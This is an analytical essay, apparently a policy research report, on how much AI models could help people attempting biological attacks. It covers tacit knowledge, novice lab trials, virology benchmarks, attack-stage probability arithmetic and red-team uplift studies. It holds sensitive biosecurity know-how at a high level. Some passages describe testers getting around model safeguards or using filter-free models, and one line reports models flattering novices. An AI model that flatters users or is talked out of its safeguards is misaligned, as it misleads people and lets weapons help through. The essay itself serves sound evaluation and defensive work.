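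The case better fits the worry that AI will help experts more than novices. Most of the biosecurity specialists Transformer interviewed worried more about sophisticated actors, and the article argued that a disgruntled virology researcher with AI was more likely to succeed than an untrained person. Google and Anthropic had found something similar when they asked testers to plan biological attacks using models the companies have since replaced. The models generally helped experts work faster but confused novices by flattering them, leaving out detail and showing poor strategic judgement.

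If Ivins was guilty, the letters show that one person can have both the expertise and the willingness to attack. But the case does not establish that AI would have made him more dangerous, because he already knew how to do what prosecutors say he did. A model could at most have saved him time or helped him attempt something outside his field. The case is therefore a stronger argument for watching experts than for limiting the help AI gives them.

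AI would probably make more difference to a scientist who had a grievance and access to a laboratory but lacked Ivins's 20 years of work on one organism. A model might supply the missing expertise, and the scientist would already have the equipment and a plausible reason to use it. No known attack has tested this possibility. Of the thresholds that the Frontier Model Forum compared, Microsoft's is the closest to this case because it refers to a person with a doctorate.

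## Barriers to entry and tacit knowledge

An AI model that supplied missing expertise would help a trained scientist with a laboratory much more than an untrained person at home, who would still face many other obstacles. How much a model helps also depends on whether it can pass on expertise.

At least seven kinds of *barrier to entry* can keep a would-be attacker from acquiring a weapon, and AI affects them very differently.

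| Barrier | What the attacker lacks | What an AI model could do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Facts and written methods | Supply them |
| Practical skill | The ability to carry out a method and notice when it is going wrong | Explain and troubleshoot, but not practise on the person's behalf |
| Materials | A pathogen, or the means to make one | Advise, but not deliver anything |
| Facilities | Equipment and somewhere to use it | Advise, but not build anything |
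| Organisation | Colleagues who divide the work and report problems honestly | Stand in for some specialists |
| Secrecy | A way to do all this unnoticed | Reduce the number of people who need to know, though the AI company may see the conversations |
| Motive | The wish to attack, and the patience to keep going | Probably little |

Motive fits awkwardly on the list, because a person without it is not a would-be attacker. But a would-be attacker also has to stay motivated through months of work.

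*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) argued that information is only one part of the chain that leads to harm, and found little research on how it connects to the rest. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which introduced a set of questions for measuring models' hazardous knowledge, argued that knowledge can help people overcome obstacles to getting materials and equipment, and that those obstacles may shrink as laboratory work becomes more automated and easier to outsource. This is a fair reason to keep testing knowledge, but a weaker reason to treat it as the main barrier, since good advice is not much help in getting samples from a laboratory that guards them properly.

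### The de-skilling argument

Sociologists first wrote about "de-skilling" in factories, where machines let less trained workers do what craftsmen had done. The de-skilling argument about biological weapons is that expertise has been built into kits, machines and software, so people with less training can use techniques that once required an expert, and can therefore make a weapon.

Ouagrham-Gormley (2026), in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, writes that people have made this argument since the 1980s about one innovation after another, including DNA synthesis, synthetic biology, the gene-editing tool CRISPR and now AI. The newest version comes from Harvard's Belfer Center, which warns that language models and open-source biological tools can "substitute for previously tacit knowledge acquired with decades of experience".

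Most of the argument is true. Techniques do get easier, and biology undergraduates now routinely do work that once earned people doctorates. But the last step is doubtful, because a weapon takes many techniques, and making one easier may only move the difficulty to another. New techniques also require new skills.

No wave of biological attacks followed DNA synthesis or CRISPR, but so few people have attempted such attacks that this proves little about whether new technology makes them more likely. The earlier technologies may also be a poor guide to AI, because each simplified particular techniques, while a general-purpose model can answer questions about any technique, including why an attempt failed.

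In 2002 a team at Stony Brook University in New York announced that it had made poliovirus from synthetic DNA, using a published genetic sequence. Many commentators concluded that anyone with the sequence could do the same. Kathleen Vogel, who studies how governments assess biological threats, examined the team's work and found that it relied on a delicate preparation made from living cells, which even experienced people struggled to get right from written instructions. The laboratory had been working with poliovirus for years. The published method was complete by the standards of a scientific journal, but it assumed a good deal of practical knowledge.

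### What written instructions leave out

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people gain through practice or shared work and that written instructions do not convey. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi made the idea famous in the 1950s and 1960s. In the 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories trying to copy a new kind of laser. He found that no laboratory succeeded from published papers alone, and that all those that succeeded had been in contact with people who had already built one.

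The term covers several kinds of know-how, and a model's chances of passing them on vary a lot.

- *Bodily* knowledge is in the hands and senses. Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, describes the muscle memory and sense memory that delicate laboratory procedures require, which people mostly learn from a mentor. A model can describe a movement, and perhaps comment on a photograph of the result, but the person still has to practise.
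- *Verbalisable* knowledge is what an expert could explain but has usually not written down, such as what a cloudy sample probably means. A model is well suited to passing this on if enough of it has reached the model's training data.
- *Communal* knowledge belongs to a team. Each member knows a part, nobody knows the whole, and much of it disappears when the team breaks up. A model might replace some of the members, but it cannot have learned what a particular secret team knew.
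- *Organisational* knowledge lies in habits of work, such as how people record failures and whether a junior scientist can contradict a senior one. A model can recommend good habits, but following them is up to the people involved.

The categories overlap in practice. A scientist who says a culture "looks wrong" is relying on a trained eye, but may also be able to explain the problem if asked.

Before chatbots arrived, Revill and Jefferson took a middle position, arguing that information technology had already partly eroded some tacit knowledge. Online video, for example, shows what a printed method can only describe.

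### Five years at Stepnogorsk

Ouagrham-Gormley's main evidence comes from the Soviet biological weapons programme. Scientists at a Russian institute designed an anthrax weapon, and the programme assigned production to a plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. Although the plant received detailed protocols and samples of the agent, it took five years to produce the weapon.

The documents did not contain all the knowledge the staff at Stepnogorsk needed, and the staff filled the gaps only when a team from the Russian institute came to work beside them. They then spent three more years adapting the process to their own equipment, skills and local conditions, and the resulting weapon differed from the original design. A Soviet smallpox weapon reportedly also needed its designers' help on site.

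She draws several lessons for AI. Even flawless instructions contain only explicit knowledge, which someone has to adapt to the place where the work is done. Novices need the most help but cannot tell whether a model's advice is right, so a model that makes occasional serious errors may be least useful to them. Most assessments of AI stop at making a biological agent, which is not yet a weapon. Later stages take other skills, and a covert programme has to combine them in secret, which tends to make it worse at learning.

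The Soviet case is good evidence that protocols and samples can be insufficient even for well-funded professionals. It is less helpful for judging the attackers AI companies mostly have in mind. Staff at Stepnogorsk were trying to produce a weapon on an industrial scale and to military standards. A terrorist might settle for something small and unreliable, but would have to make it without the plant or the visiting experts.

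An AI model in the visitors' place could have answered questions at any hour, which documents cannot do. But the visitors had made this weapon themselves, and what they had learned from doing so was secret and partly unwritten. A model trained on public text would have offered general microbiology, which might have helped more to shorten the three years of adaptation than to fill the original gaps.

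She would therefore concentrate on disrupting how programmes acquire expertise and fit their parts together. Export controls, for instance, force a covert programme to buy equipment from several sources, and the pieces may not work well together. She is wary of regulating AI based on worst-case scenarios, and would first observe what scientists who use it can and cannot do. Some early evidence of that kind fits her view. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT which found that researchers were using AI heavily but getting less help from it in the laboratory.

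### Brent and McKelvey's reply

*Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, RAND, 2025) argues that safety assessments have been too reassuring because they rely too much on tacit knowledge as a barrier. Brent and McKelvey think that much of what makes a technical project succeed can be put into words, and that models can already do this.

One of their examples is the Norwegian ultranationalist Anders Breivik, who carried out difficult chemical syntheses to build the bomb he set off in Oslo in 2011. They also discuss past efforts to document how to produce contagious viruses. They then question three models from 2024, Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, about recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA. They report that the models gave accurate guidance, and conclude that models can already guide a motivated person towards a biological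 weapon. Vogel had used the same virus to show how much published methods leave out.

Breivik is a counterexample to the idea that complicated technical work always needs a mentor. But he was doing chemistry, which is easier than biology to learn from books, as Danzig and colleagues argued in their study of Aum. The conversations about poliovirus are more relevant, but they do not prove enough to support the conclusion, because nobody tested whether a novice could follow the instructions. Brent is also a molecular biologist, so he knew what to ask and could recognise a good answer, which Ouagrham-Gormley says a novice cannot do.

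One weakness in the case for tacit knowledge is that it can become impossible to refute. Whenever an AI model's output explains something that people used to call tacit, a defender can reply that it was never tacit, or that some other kind of tacit knowledge remains. To avoid this, a defender has to say in advance which tasks novices will fail at even with correct advice.

*The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (2026), written by Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and four colleagues for the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, ranks laboratory skills by how long people take to learn them. Basic manual techniques take days with supervision and weeks without. Following a whole protocol in order, and recognising common failures, takes weeks to months. Adapting a protocol to local conditions takes months to years, and diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years. Jia and colleagues accept that the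 skills that take longest to learn are a serious barrier, but argue that treating them and pipetting as a single barrier makes it look higher than it is.

Jia and colleagues believe that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, but Ouagrham-Gormley believes that people will always have to adapt a method to local conditions, a skill that takes months or years to learn.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

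SecureBio also developed the Virology Capabilities Test, which is intended to measure tacit knowledge that can be put into words. Its 322 questions describe practical problems in virology experiments, often with an image, and ask what has gone wrong or what to do. They are meant to be hard to answer by searching the web. Test-takers score on a question only if they select every correct statement from a list and no incorrect ones, so even knowledgeable people get low scores.

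About three dozen expert virologists averaged 22% on questions that matched their own specialties. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, scored about 44%. According to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, o3 beat 94% of the experts. The magazine article *Bio hazards* (2026) reported that the latest models were scoring between 55% and 61% by May 2026.

These results indicate that a model can learn at least some troubleshooting from text, even though textbooks do not teach it. But experts wrote the questions, and each one already contains the relevant details in the right vocabulary. A novice whose experiment had failed would first have to notice those details.

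The same article reports that novices who took the test with the help of AI models scored 28%, well below what the best models scored on their own. The figure comes from a wider study by Zhang and colleagues (2026), *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. In that study, novices with AI were about four times as accurate on computer-based tasks as novices with only the internet, but models working alone often did better still. In effect, the novices failed to draw out some of the models' knowledge, even on tasks that involved no lab work.

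### The Active Site trial

The best evidence on novices in a real laboratory comes from Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. The trial randomly assigned 77 of them to a group that could use AI models and the internet, and 76 to a group that could use only the internet. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety filters for dangerous requests switched off.

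The participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Using harmless materials, they worked towards five goals that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence: measuring small volumes of liquid accurately, keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. They received no instruction or protocols, and had to choose their own materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

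The main measure was how many people completed all three central tasks, which involved cells, DNA and a virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did so. The difference was far from statistically significant.

Other results leaned towards the AI group, which had higher success rates on four of the five tasks. In cell culture, 68.8% succeeded against 55.3%, and the gap was statistically significant among people who attended nearly every session. When the researchers pooled all the tasks in a statistical model, their best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from a reduction of about a quarter to a 2.6-fold increase. The trial is therefore good evidence against an enormous effect from the models of mid-2025, but it provides much less evidence about a moderate one.

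The trial's designers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. Experts and professional-standard forecasters, surveyed separately, had predicted 12% and 27%. With so few people finishing in either group, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. The finding of "no significant difference" therefore does not show that there was no difference.

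The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, did not have to obtain anything secretly, and worked on simplified tasks without having to combine them into one continuous process. It was also harder in some ways, because they could not study at home or ask anyone for help, and they had only eight weeks. Many made limited use of the models, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph. A determined attacker might put in more effort, although participants who used AI more heavily did no better at cell culture.

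The UK's AI Security Institute has been more positive about what novices can do. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* quotes its conclusion that novices with a language model's help "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks". This is compatible with the Active Site result, because some of Active Site's novices also succeeded, including some who had no AI.

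### Hands or advice?

Many people read the trial as a victory for tacit knowledge. The details are more awkward for both sides.

More than half of the internet group managed cell culture without a teacher, far more than the researchers had expected. Cell culture was supposed to be the clearest example of hands-on skill. It requires sterile technique and an eye for whether cells look healthy, and biologists traditionally learn it beside someone experienced. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, above any single AI model. It seems people can learn at least this much hands-on skill in a few weeks from videos and practice. Whether or not AI is involved, this counts against the stronger claims about side-by-side learning.

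Assembling DNA went much worse. One of the main difficulties was planning which pieces of DNA would fit together and by what method. The models of 2025 often got this wrong, though it is something a model should be good at. Joe Torres, who co-authored the trial, told *Bio hazards* that they would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked, all except finishing the DNA assembly.

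*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a joint analysis by SecureBio and RAND researchers, re-examined the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. The original trial had counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials, but only 12 of them succeeded, so the problem seemed to be poor lab technique. However, many of the 56 had requested both right and wrong pieces of DNA and then used the wrong ones. By the new count, only 29 people made a final attempt that could have worked. Twelve successes out of 29 is 41%, about twice the rate implied by the original count.

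If the models had given everyone correct advice, and 41% of the 60 people who got as far as requesting materials had succeeded, about 25 would have finished the task instead of 12. This estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may have been more careful or more able in general, and so would have done better at the bench as well. It also covers only one of the three central tasks. But it suggests that bad advice, which better models can fix, explains a good part of the failure.

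Ouagrham-Gormley's point that novices cannot check a model's answers looks right for the models in this trial, but it matters less as models improve. Someone following a satellite navigation system does not need to be able to check the route if the system is nearly always right.

### Models of 2026

Both o3 and the models in the trial are now well out of date. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes that 2025 models made, and handle badly written questions better. The researchers expect future trials to find more uplift.

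Other tests of recent models concern the harder skills on Jia and colleagues' list. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026) consists of 149 tasks based on changes that working scientists made to published laboratory methods. The model must adapt the method and track how each change affects later steps, a problem close to the one that took three years at Stepnogorsk. Claude Opus 5 scored 59.2%, and the other eight models scored between 34.1% and 47.1%. These scores are respectable for a skill that takes people months or years to learn, but the models are not reliable enough for someone who cannot spot their errors.

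Models did less well at deciding what to do next. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the real records of drug and genomics projects up to a point where the laboratory had made a decision, and asked for the next experiment. The two best models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria, which were based on the laboratory's decision. The models interpreted earlier results well, and a one-sentence hint was often enough to show that they had the relevant knowledge. An expert could provide such a hint, but a novice mostly could not. The scores are rough because there were only 20 tasks, and a laboratory's own decision is not always the only good one.

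Knowledge tests are becoming less informative as models improve. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that many tasks in existing biology tests now provide little information, although recent models have improved most on the difficult tasks thought to matter for real risks.

Robots might also make some human skill unnecessary. *ABC-Bench* (2026) found that models could write valid instructions for a robot that moves liquids between containers, including the correct steps for a routine DNA assembly. The researchers then tried this on a real robot, with a person photographing the equipment and telling the model what was in each container. According to Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), OpenAI's latest tests include a simulation of a longer workflow. This kind of automation could reduce the need for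 hands-on skill more directly than any chatbot can. But few lone attackers own a robot, and a commercial laboratory that rents one out can ask what the customer is making.

None of this replaces a trial with people. Active Site planned to publish a follow-up later in 2026, but no results seem to have come out by early December. The claim that current models give novices substantial help in the laboratory is therefore plausible but untested.

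### What would settle the dispute

The most useful next step would be to repeat the trial with current models and more participants. One of the original trial's organisers, writing for METR, gives an uplift of 15 percentage points as an example of a result that would change the assessment. Added to the original 6.6%, that would mean about one novice in five completed the central tasks with AI. If the completion rate stayed near 7% even though the models' advice was now correct, the case that tacit knowledge is a barrier would be much stronger.

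But a trial with only two groups can't show why people fail. A better trial would add a third group with correct instructions written by an expert, and a fourth with an experienced biologist in the room. If the written instructions helped as much as the biologist, most of the missing knowledge could be put into words, and Brent and McKelvey would be right about these tasks. Ouagrham-Gormley would be right about them if only the biologist made a difference. Comparing the AI group with the others would show how much of a mentor's job a model can do.

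She could fairly object that even this covers only the first stage of making a weapon, in a laboratory that somebody else built. Testing communal and organisational knowledge would require a different experiment, with teams working for months. No one can run that experiment with a real weapon, but drug companies regularly move the production of vaccines and other biological products between factories, a legal and well-documented process similar to what happened at Stepnogorsk. If AI sharply reduced the time these transfers take and the number of experts who have to travel, that would be evidence against the strongest part of her view.

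Even if a trial clearly showed that AI improves novices' lab skills, the other barriers would remain. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters what they would conclude if a future version of the trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed. The forecasters associated that result with twice the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

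## Dividing an attack into stages

Laboratory work is only one part of a biological attack. Analysts use an attack-stage model, which divides an attack into successive steps that must all succeed, to judge how much the danger increases when an attacker gets help with one of them. Arms control specialists used this approach long before anyone tested a language model.

### Steps in a weapons programme

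In December 1993 the Office of Technology Assessment's *Technologies Underlying Weapons of Mass Destruction* compared the hurdles a state would face in developing nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. For each kind, it covered materials, staff, design knowledge, equipment, production and turning the product into a usable weapon. The purpose was to find steps that are slow or difficult without outside help, because other governments could intervene there. Steps that are easy or rely on widely available equipment "make poor candidates for control efforts".

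The greatest obstacle for most countries seeking a nuclear weapon was getting the nuclear material. The Office of Technology Assessment therefore thought strict limits on exporting supercomputers would matter little compared with limits on the technology for producing that material. By the same reasoning, a government deciding whether to restrict what AI models can explain would first want to know whether getting an explanation is a hard step for an attacker.

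The 1993 paper was about states, but the foreword to its companion volume, the Office of Technology Assessment's *Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1993), already warned that such weapons gave "small nations and even subnational groups" the power to kill on a huge scale.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states are not turning civilian nuclear material into weapons, routinely does this kind of analysis. In acquisition-path analysis, its staff identify plausible routes a state could take to get material for a bomb. The state might divert material it has declared, misuse a declared facility or build a secret one. According to the IAEA's *Development of a Safeguards approach*, the staff then set objectives for the steps along each path and choose safeguards to meet them. *Formalizing Acquisition Path Analysis for the IAEA's State-Level Concept* describes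 a version that maps the routes as a network, ranks them and weighs the state's options for cheating or complying. Unlike a single list of steps, a network can represent a state switching to another route when one is blocked.

Computer security borrowed the term "kill chain" from the American military, which used it for the steps between finding a target and striking it. In 2011 researchers at the defence company Lockheed Martin applied it to computer network break-ins, which they divided into seven phases. They concluded that a defender needs to interrupt only one phase, because an intruder has to complete them all. The "pathway defeat" that Mary Ellen Callahan's office at Homeland Security recommended to AI developers in 2024 relies on the same idea.

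### Multiplying the stages

If an attack has five stages, its chance of success is:

P(success) = P(1) × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1–2) × P(4 given 1–3) × P(5 given 1–4)

Each term after the first is the chance that someone who has completed all the earlier stages completes the next one. The condition matters because people who reach the fourth stage are probably more capable than the average person who starts. A test that gives the fourth stage to average people may therefore make it look harder than it is for those who get that far.

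The following numbers are invented. The third column doubles the attacker's chance at one stage, and the last improves every stage by a quarter.

| Stage | No AI | Production doubled | Every stage a quarter better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 80% | 80% | 100% |
| Obtaining materials | 10% | 10% | 12.5% |
| Production | 20% | 40% | 25% |
| Preparation | 25% | 25% | 31.25% |
| Release | 50% | 50% | 62.5% |
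| **Whole attack** | **0.2%** | **0.4%** | **0.61%** |

Doubling the chance of success at one stage doubles the chance that the whole attack succeeds, from one in 500 to one in 250. Raising the chance by 25% at each of five stages about triples it, because the improvements multiply. An AI model that helps slightly at every stage could therefore be more dangerous than one that helps a lot at a single stage.

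Help at any one stage can also raise the overall chance of success by only a limited amount. This attacker already has an 80% chance of producing a good plan, so even perfect planning advice would raise the overall chance only from one in 500 to one in 400. A guaranteed supply of materials would multiply the original chance by ten, but an AI model may be of little help in obtaining them.

The same arithmetic helps explain why forecasters associated a fivefold improvement in novices' laboratory success with only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. A fivefold gain at one stage should make novices five times as likely to succeed overall. But if novices accounted for a quarter of the original risk, multiplying their share by five would double the total. The forecasters may also have doubted that success in a trial would carry over to a real attack.

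### Where the arithmetic misleads

The formula follows from the definition of conditional probability. Mistakes come from the numbers people put into it, especially when they estimate each stage separately.

One problem with multiplying the average chances of success at each stage is that the same cause can affect several stages. Suppose that ten groups in every 100 are competent and have a 90% chance of success at each of five stages, while the other 90 have a 10% chance at each. The average chance at each stage is 18%, and raising that to the fifth power gives an overall chance of about one in 5,300. The true chance is about one in 17, roughly 300 times higher, because the competent groups are good at every stage and account for nearly all the successes.

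Competence, secrecy, money and good management each affect an attacker's chances at more than one stage. An AI model that advised the attacker throughout would do the same. It could improve all the stages, or spoil them all if it based its later advice on an early mistake.

Attackers can also try again. A stage with a 20% chance of success has about a 49% chance of working at least once in three attempts if the attempts are independent. Attempts often aren't independent, since a group that misunderstands its problem will probably repeat the same mistake, as Aum seems to have done. Still, an estimate based on a single attempt will be too low for a group with the money and patience to keep trying.

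Finally, an attacker may find a way around a stage, as the sender of the 2001 anthrax letters did by using a strain that laboratories already held. An estimate based on the stages an outsider would face would also be badly misleading for an insider like Bruce Ivins, because most of the stages that defeat novices would hardly have hindered him.

### The Homeland Security assessment

The most ambitious use of these methods for terrorism was the Department of Homeland Security's Bioterrorism Risk Assessment. In an April 2004 directive, President Bush ordered assessments of biological threats every two years, and the department completed the first in 2006. It covered 28 agents, one of them engineered. A contractor built an event tree, a diagram that branches at each decision or event between a terrorist's choice to attack and the final consequences. Dozens of weapons experts supplied probabilities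 for the branches, and computer models estimated the casualties. The department then ranked the agents by risk, hoping to use the results to guide its biodefence spending.

At the department's request, the National Research Council set up a committee to review the work. In its report, *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), the committee found mathematical mistakes and models far more detailed than the data could support. Parnell, Borio and three other committee members (2008) summarized the committee's objections in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*. They wrote that so much detail created an illusion of precision, since even for anthrax nobody had the medical data the models required.

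The committee's main objection was that the event tree used experts' probabilities for a terrorist's choice of target or weapon in the same way that engineers use probabilities for an earthquake or a failed reactor. Terrorists take account of what the defender has done when they choose, so the committee wanted the analysis to calculate the probability of each choice instead of taking it as an input.

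Parnell and colleagues illustrated this with the attacks of September 2001. Experts would have assigned small probabilities to al-Qaeda choosing the World Trade Center and to its using aircraft as weapons. Multiplying these by the expected deaths would have made the risk look insignificant. As a criticism of event trees, the example is not quite fair, because any exact scenario is improbable and the total risk is the sum over all scenarios. It is better evidence that ranking individual scenarios can mislead, since al-Qaeda did not pick its plan at random.

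The objection matters most when a government is deciding which defences to buy. Suppose attackers can use either of two methods, one with a 4% chance of success and the other with 3%, and experts think each is equally likely to be used. The average chance of success is 3.5%. If the government buys a defence that cuts the first method's chance to 1%, and the experts still treat the methods as equally likely, the average falls to 2%, a reduction of 43%. But an attacker who always picks the better method will switch to the second, so the real chance falls from 4% to 3%, a reduction of 25%.

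The committee proposed three alternatives. One would model the terrorists' actions as decisions. Another would model the defender's investments, the attacker's response to them and the defender's reaction to the attack. The third would use game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what an opponent does.

The department disputed much of this. In a technical review of the committee's draft, DHS (2008) admitted only one mathematical error, which it said had not affected the results. It also said that the intelligence analysts who supplied the probabilities had already considered what terrorists wanted and how they made decisions. One committee member had agreed at a meeting that analysts could take these factors into account.

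DHS had a stronger reply about the proposed alternative models. Its staff thought these models assumed an attacker who always knew which choice would do the most damage, which the American government could not always predict even with years of sophisticated modelling. A realistic model would have to use the consequences that terrorists expect, and nobody had good data on those. Aum's history supports this reply, since an analyst who assumed the cult would choose its best option would not have expected it to keep returning to biological weapons.

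Both sides were partly right. The department's experts could allow for terrorists' aims in their estimates, but fixed estimates cannot show how terrorists would respond to a defence that does not exist yet. *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2016), by a later National Academies committee, took a more favourable view of event trees and recommended them for exploring terrorist attacks on nuclear plants, with experts judging how the attackers would adapt.

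The critics accepted the post-2001 template. Parnell and colleagues used a passage from the committee's report as the epigraph to their article, and it describes bioengineering as now "available to small terrorist groups and even to deranged individuals". But they objected to the department's method of calculating the danger, which they thought produced too low an estimate.

### Three studies of attack planning

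AI evaluators adopted the stages before they tried to use them in calculations. In an early exercise in 2023, small groups of students with no scientific training used chatbots to plan a biological attack. The researchers concluded that language models would make dangerous pathogens widely accessible. But *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* pointed out that the researchers had not compared the chatbots with an ordinary internet search, so they had not measured uplift.

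RAND's *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) compared attack planning with and without AI models. Its 12 main teams, each made up of three researchers, played groups such as a doomsday cult or a private military company. Four teams had only the internet, and eight also had one of two AI models from the summer of 2023. Each team had seven weeks to write a plan. Four experts then scored the plans on biology and four on operations, using a scale from 1 to 9.

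The researchers combined the two scores with a geometric mean, the square root of their product, so that a team could not fully make up for bad biology with good operations. One team scored 1.25 for biology and 4.50 for operations, which gave it a combined score of 2.37 instead of the 2.88 it would have received from an ordinary average. This method applies the logic of an attack-stage model in a milder form, since a weak stage in that model would lower the score more.

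Teams with AI averaged 3.30 and teams without it 3.52, a difference that could easily be due to chance. No plan was good enough to carry out. Walsh (2024) quoted RAND's conclusion that language models "do not increase the risk" of a biological attack by a non-state actor. A comparison of eight teams with four cannot support such a firm claim. The report was more cautious and said the researchers had not measured how far the models were from being useful.

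The details are more informative than the averages. One of the two models refused so many questions that its users went back to searching the web. This is a small example of the adaptation that the National Research Council had described, and it means the exercise tested the model's safeguards as well as its knowledge. One team with the other model said it had got the information it needed, but then produced the worst plan of the 12. An extra team of people skilled at getting around safeguards got the highest score. Mouton and colleagues attributed its success to careful reading of scientific papers, not to the model, and its plan also did not go through a group scoring process that lowered most other scores. Differences between teams seem to have mattered more than access to AI.

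OpenAI published its own study, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), the same month. Gryphon Scientific wrote the study's five tasks, one for each stage from having an idea to releasing an agent. The 100 participants were 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 people who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4.

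On a ten-point scale, GPT-4 raised the average accuracy of the experts' answers by 0.88 and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for making many comparisons. OpenAI added in a footnote that the difference would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy. It also argued that the usual statistical standards are a poor fit for this problem, because they guard mainly against false alarms, and missing a real danger could be much worse. The larger gain among experts is hard to interpret because they had a special version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions, while the students had the public version and spent some of their time trying to get around its refusals.

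The study covered all five stages, but it could not estimate the chance of completing an attack. As a precaution, each task involved a different agent, so that nobody could combine the answers into a real plan. Because no answer depended on one from the previous stage, the researchers measured five separate abilities rather than the conditional probabilities that the formula needs. An accuracy score is not a probability either, and a participant who scored eight out of ten might still have left out something essential.

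In its May 2025 trial, Anthropic asked participants for a single, complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days. The control group had basic internet resources, and the others also had a Claude model without safeguards. Deloitte, which had bought Gryphon the year before, graded the plans. The average score was 25% for the control group, 42% for people with Claude Sonnet 4, and 63% for people with Claude Opus 4, about 2.5 times the control group's score.

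Anthropic had decided that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and that a ratio of 5, or a gain of 80 percentage points, would add significant risk. Because the control group scored 25%, a perfect score would have been only four times as high, a gain of 75 points, so no model could have reached the upper threshold in that trial. The result for Opus 4 was below the lower threshold, but Anthropic thought it was close enough to justify releasing the model with stronger safeguards.

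Every participant's plan contained at least one critical failure. A grader who adds up marks can give a plan 63% even if it contains an error that would stop it from working, whereas in a chain where every stage must succeed, that error would reduce the total to zero. The trial was good evidence that Claude improved people's plans, but much weaker evidence about how many more of those plans would have succeeded.

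Anthropic acknowledged that text-based trials are a weak substitute for real attempts. It said it also estimated success rates for the whole process, with and without an AI model, and used "a probabilistic model" to relate test results to the real world. So the company uses something like the formula, although it has not published most of the numbers.

These studies are now mainly of historical interest because the models they tested are obsolete. Few companies repeated them at the time. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (July 2025) listed a trial with human participants for only one of seven developers, Anthropic, though OpenAI had run its study on an earlier model. The results are also less independent than they look, because Gryphon was involved in RAND's and OpenAI's studies, and Gryphon's new owner graded Anthropic's.

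### Testing the whole chain

In December 2024 *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* called for researchers to analyse the whole chain of an attack, including materials, skills and facilities, instead of mainly testing access to information, which is usually an early stage. The Active Site trial has since tested some of the laboratory work, but public evidence about the later stages is still limited.

This neglect matters more if the later stages are the ones that stop people, as OpenAI's observations suggest. Its researchers were surprised by how much dangerous information was already online. Since biological attacks remained rare, they thought the main obstacle was more likely to be something else, such as laboratory access or expertise. If so, the early studies concentrated on a stage where an attacker had relatively little left to gain.

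Brent and McKelvey are far more worried about AI models than these critics are, but they want something similar. They want tests based on the structure of the task, which would show whether a model can guide someone through all the key elements of success.

The most detailed attempt so far to divide an attack into stages comes from people who study terrorism. *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models* (Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues, 2025) divides an attack with bacteria into nine categories, 27 elements and 117 tasks. One source it cites for its AI tests is a 2004 paper on assessing bioterrorism threats, which Gary Ackerman co-wrote for an international commission on weapons of mass destruction. Ten specialists helped, and their past and present employers included the FBI's directorate for weapons of mass destruction. This is unusually clear evidence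 that a counterterrorism method passed into AI evaluation.

The team wrote 1,361 usable questions that an attacker might ask. Some cover topics that biology tests leave out, such as choosing a target and avoiding the police. Others cover the decision to attempt a biological attack at all, because access to a capable model might make someone more confident of success and so more willing to try. Including that decision is an improvement on most attack-stage models, which take the attacker's intention as given, but it is hard to see how a set of questions could measure a change in someone's confidence.

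Ackerman and colleagues also showed why a single test score can mislead. On a test of 100 questions in ten equal groups, one model might answer four questions correctly in each group, scoring 40, while another answers every question correctly in five groups and none in the rest, scoring 50. If the groups were stages of an attack, which model was more dangerous would depend on the user, because the second would be very useful to someone who could manage the other five stages alone and nearly useless to someone who could not.

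They called their scheme a "schema" rather than the more usual "chain" because real attackers return to earlier steps and take alternative routes. This addresses part of the National Research Council's 2008 criticism. But even a complete list of tasks doesn't give the chance of success at each one or explain how an attacker would respond to a new safeguard.

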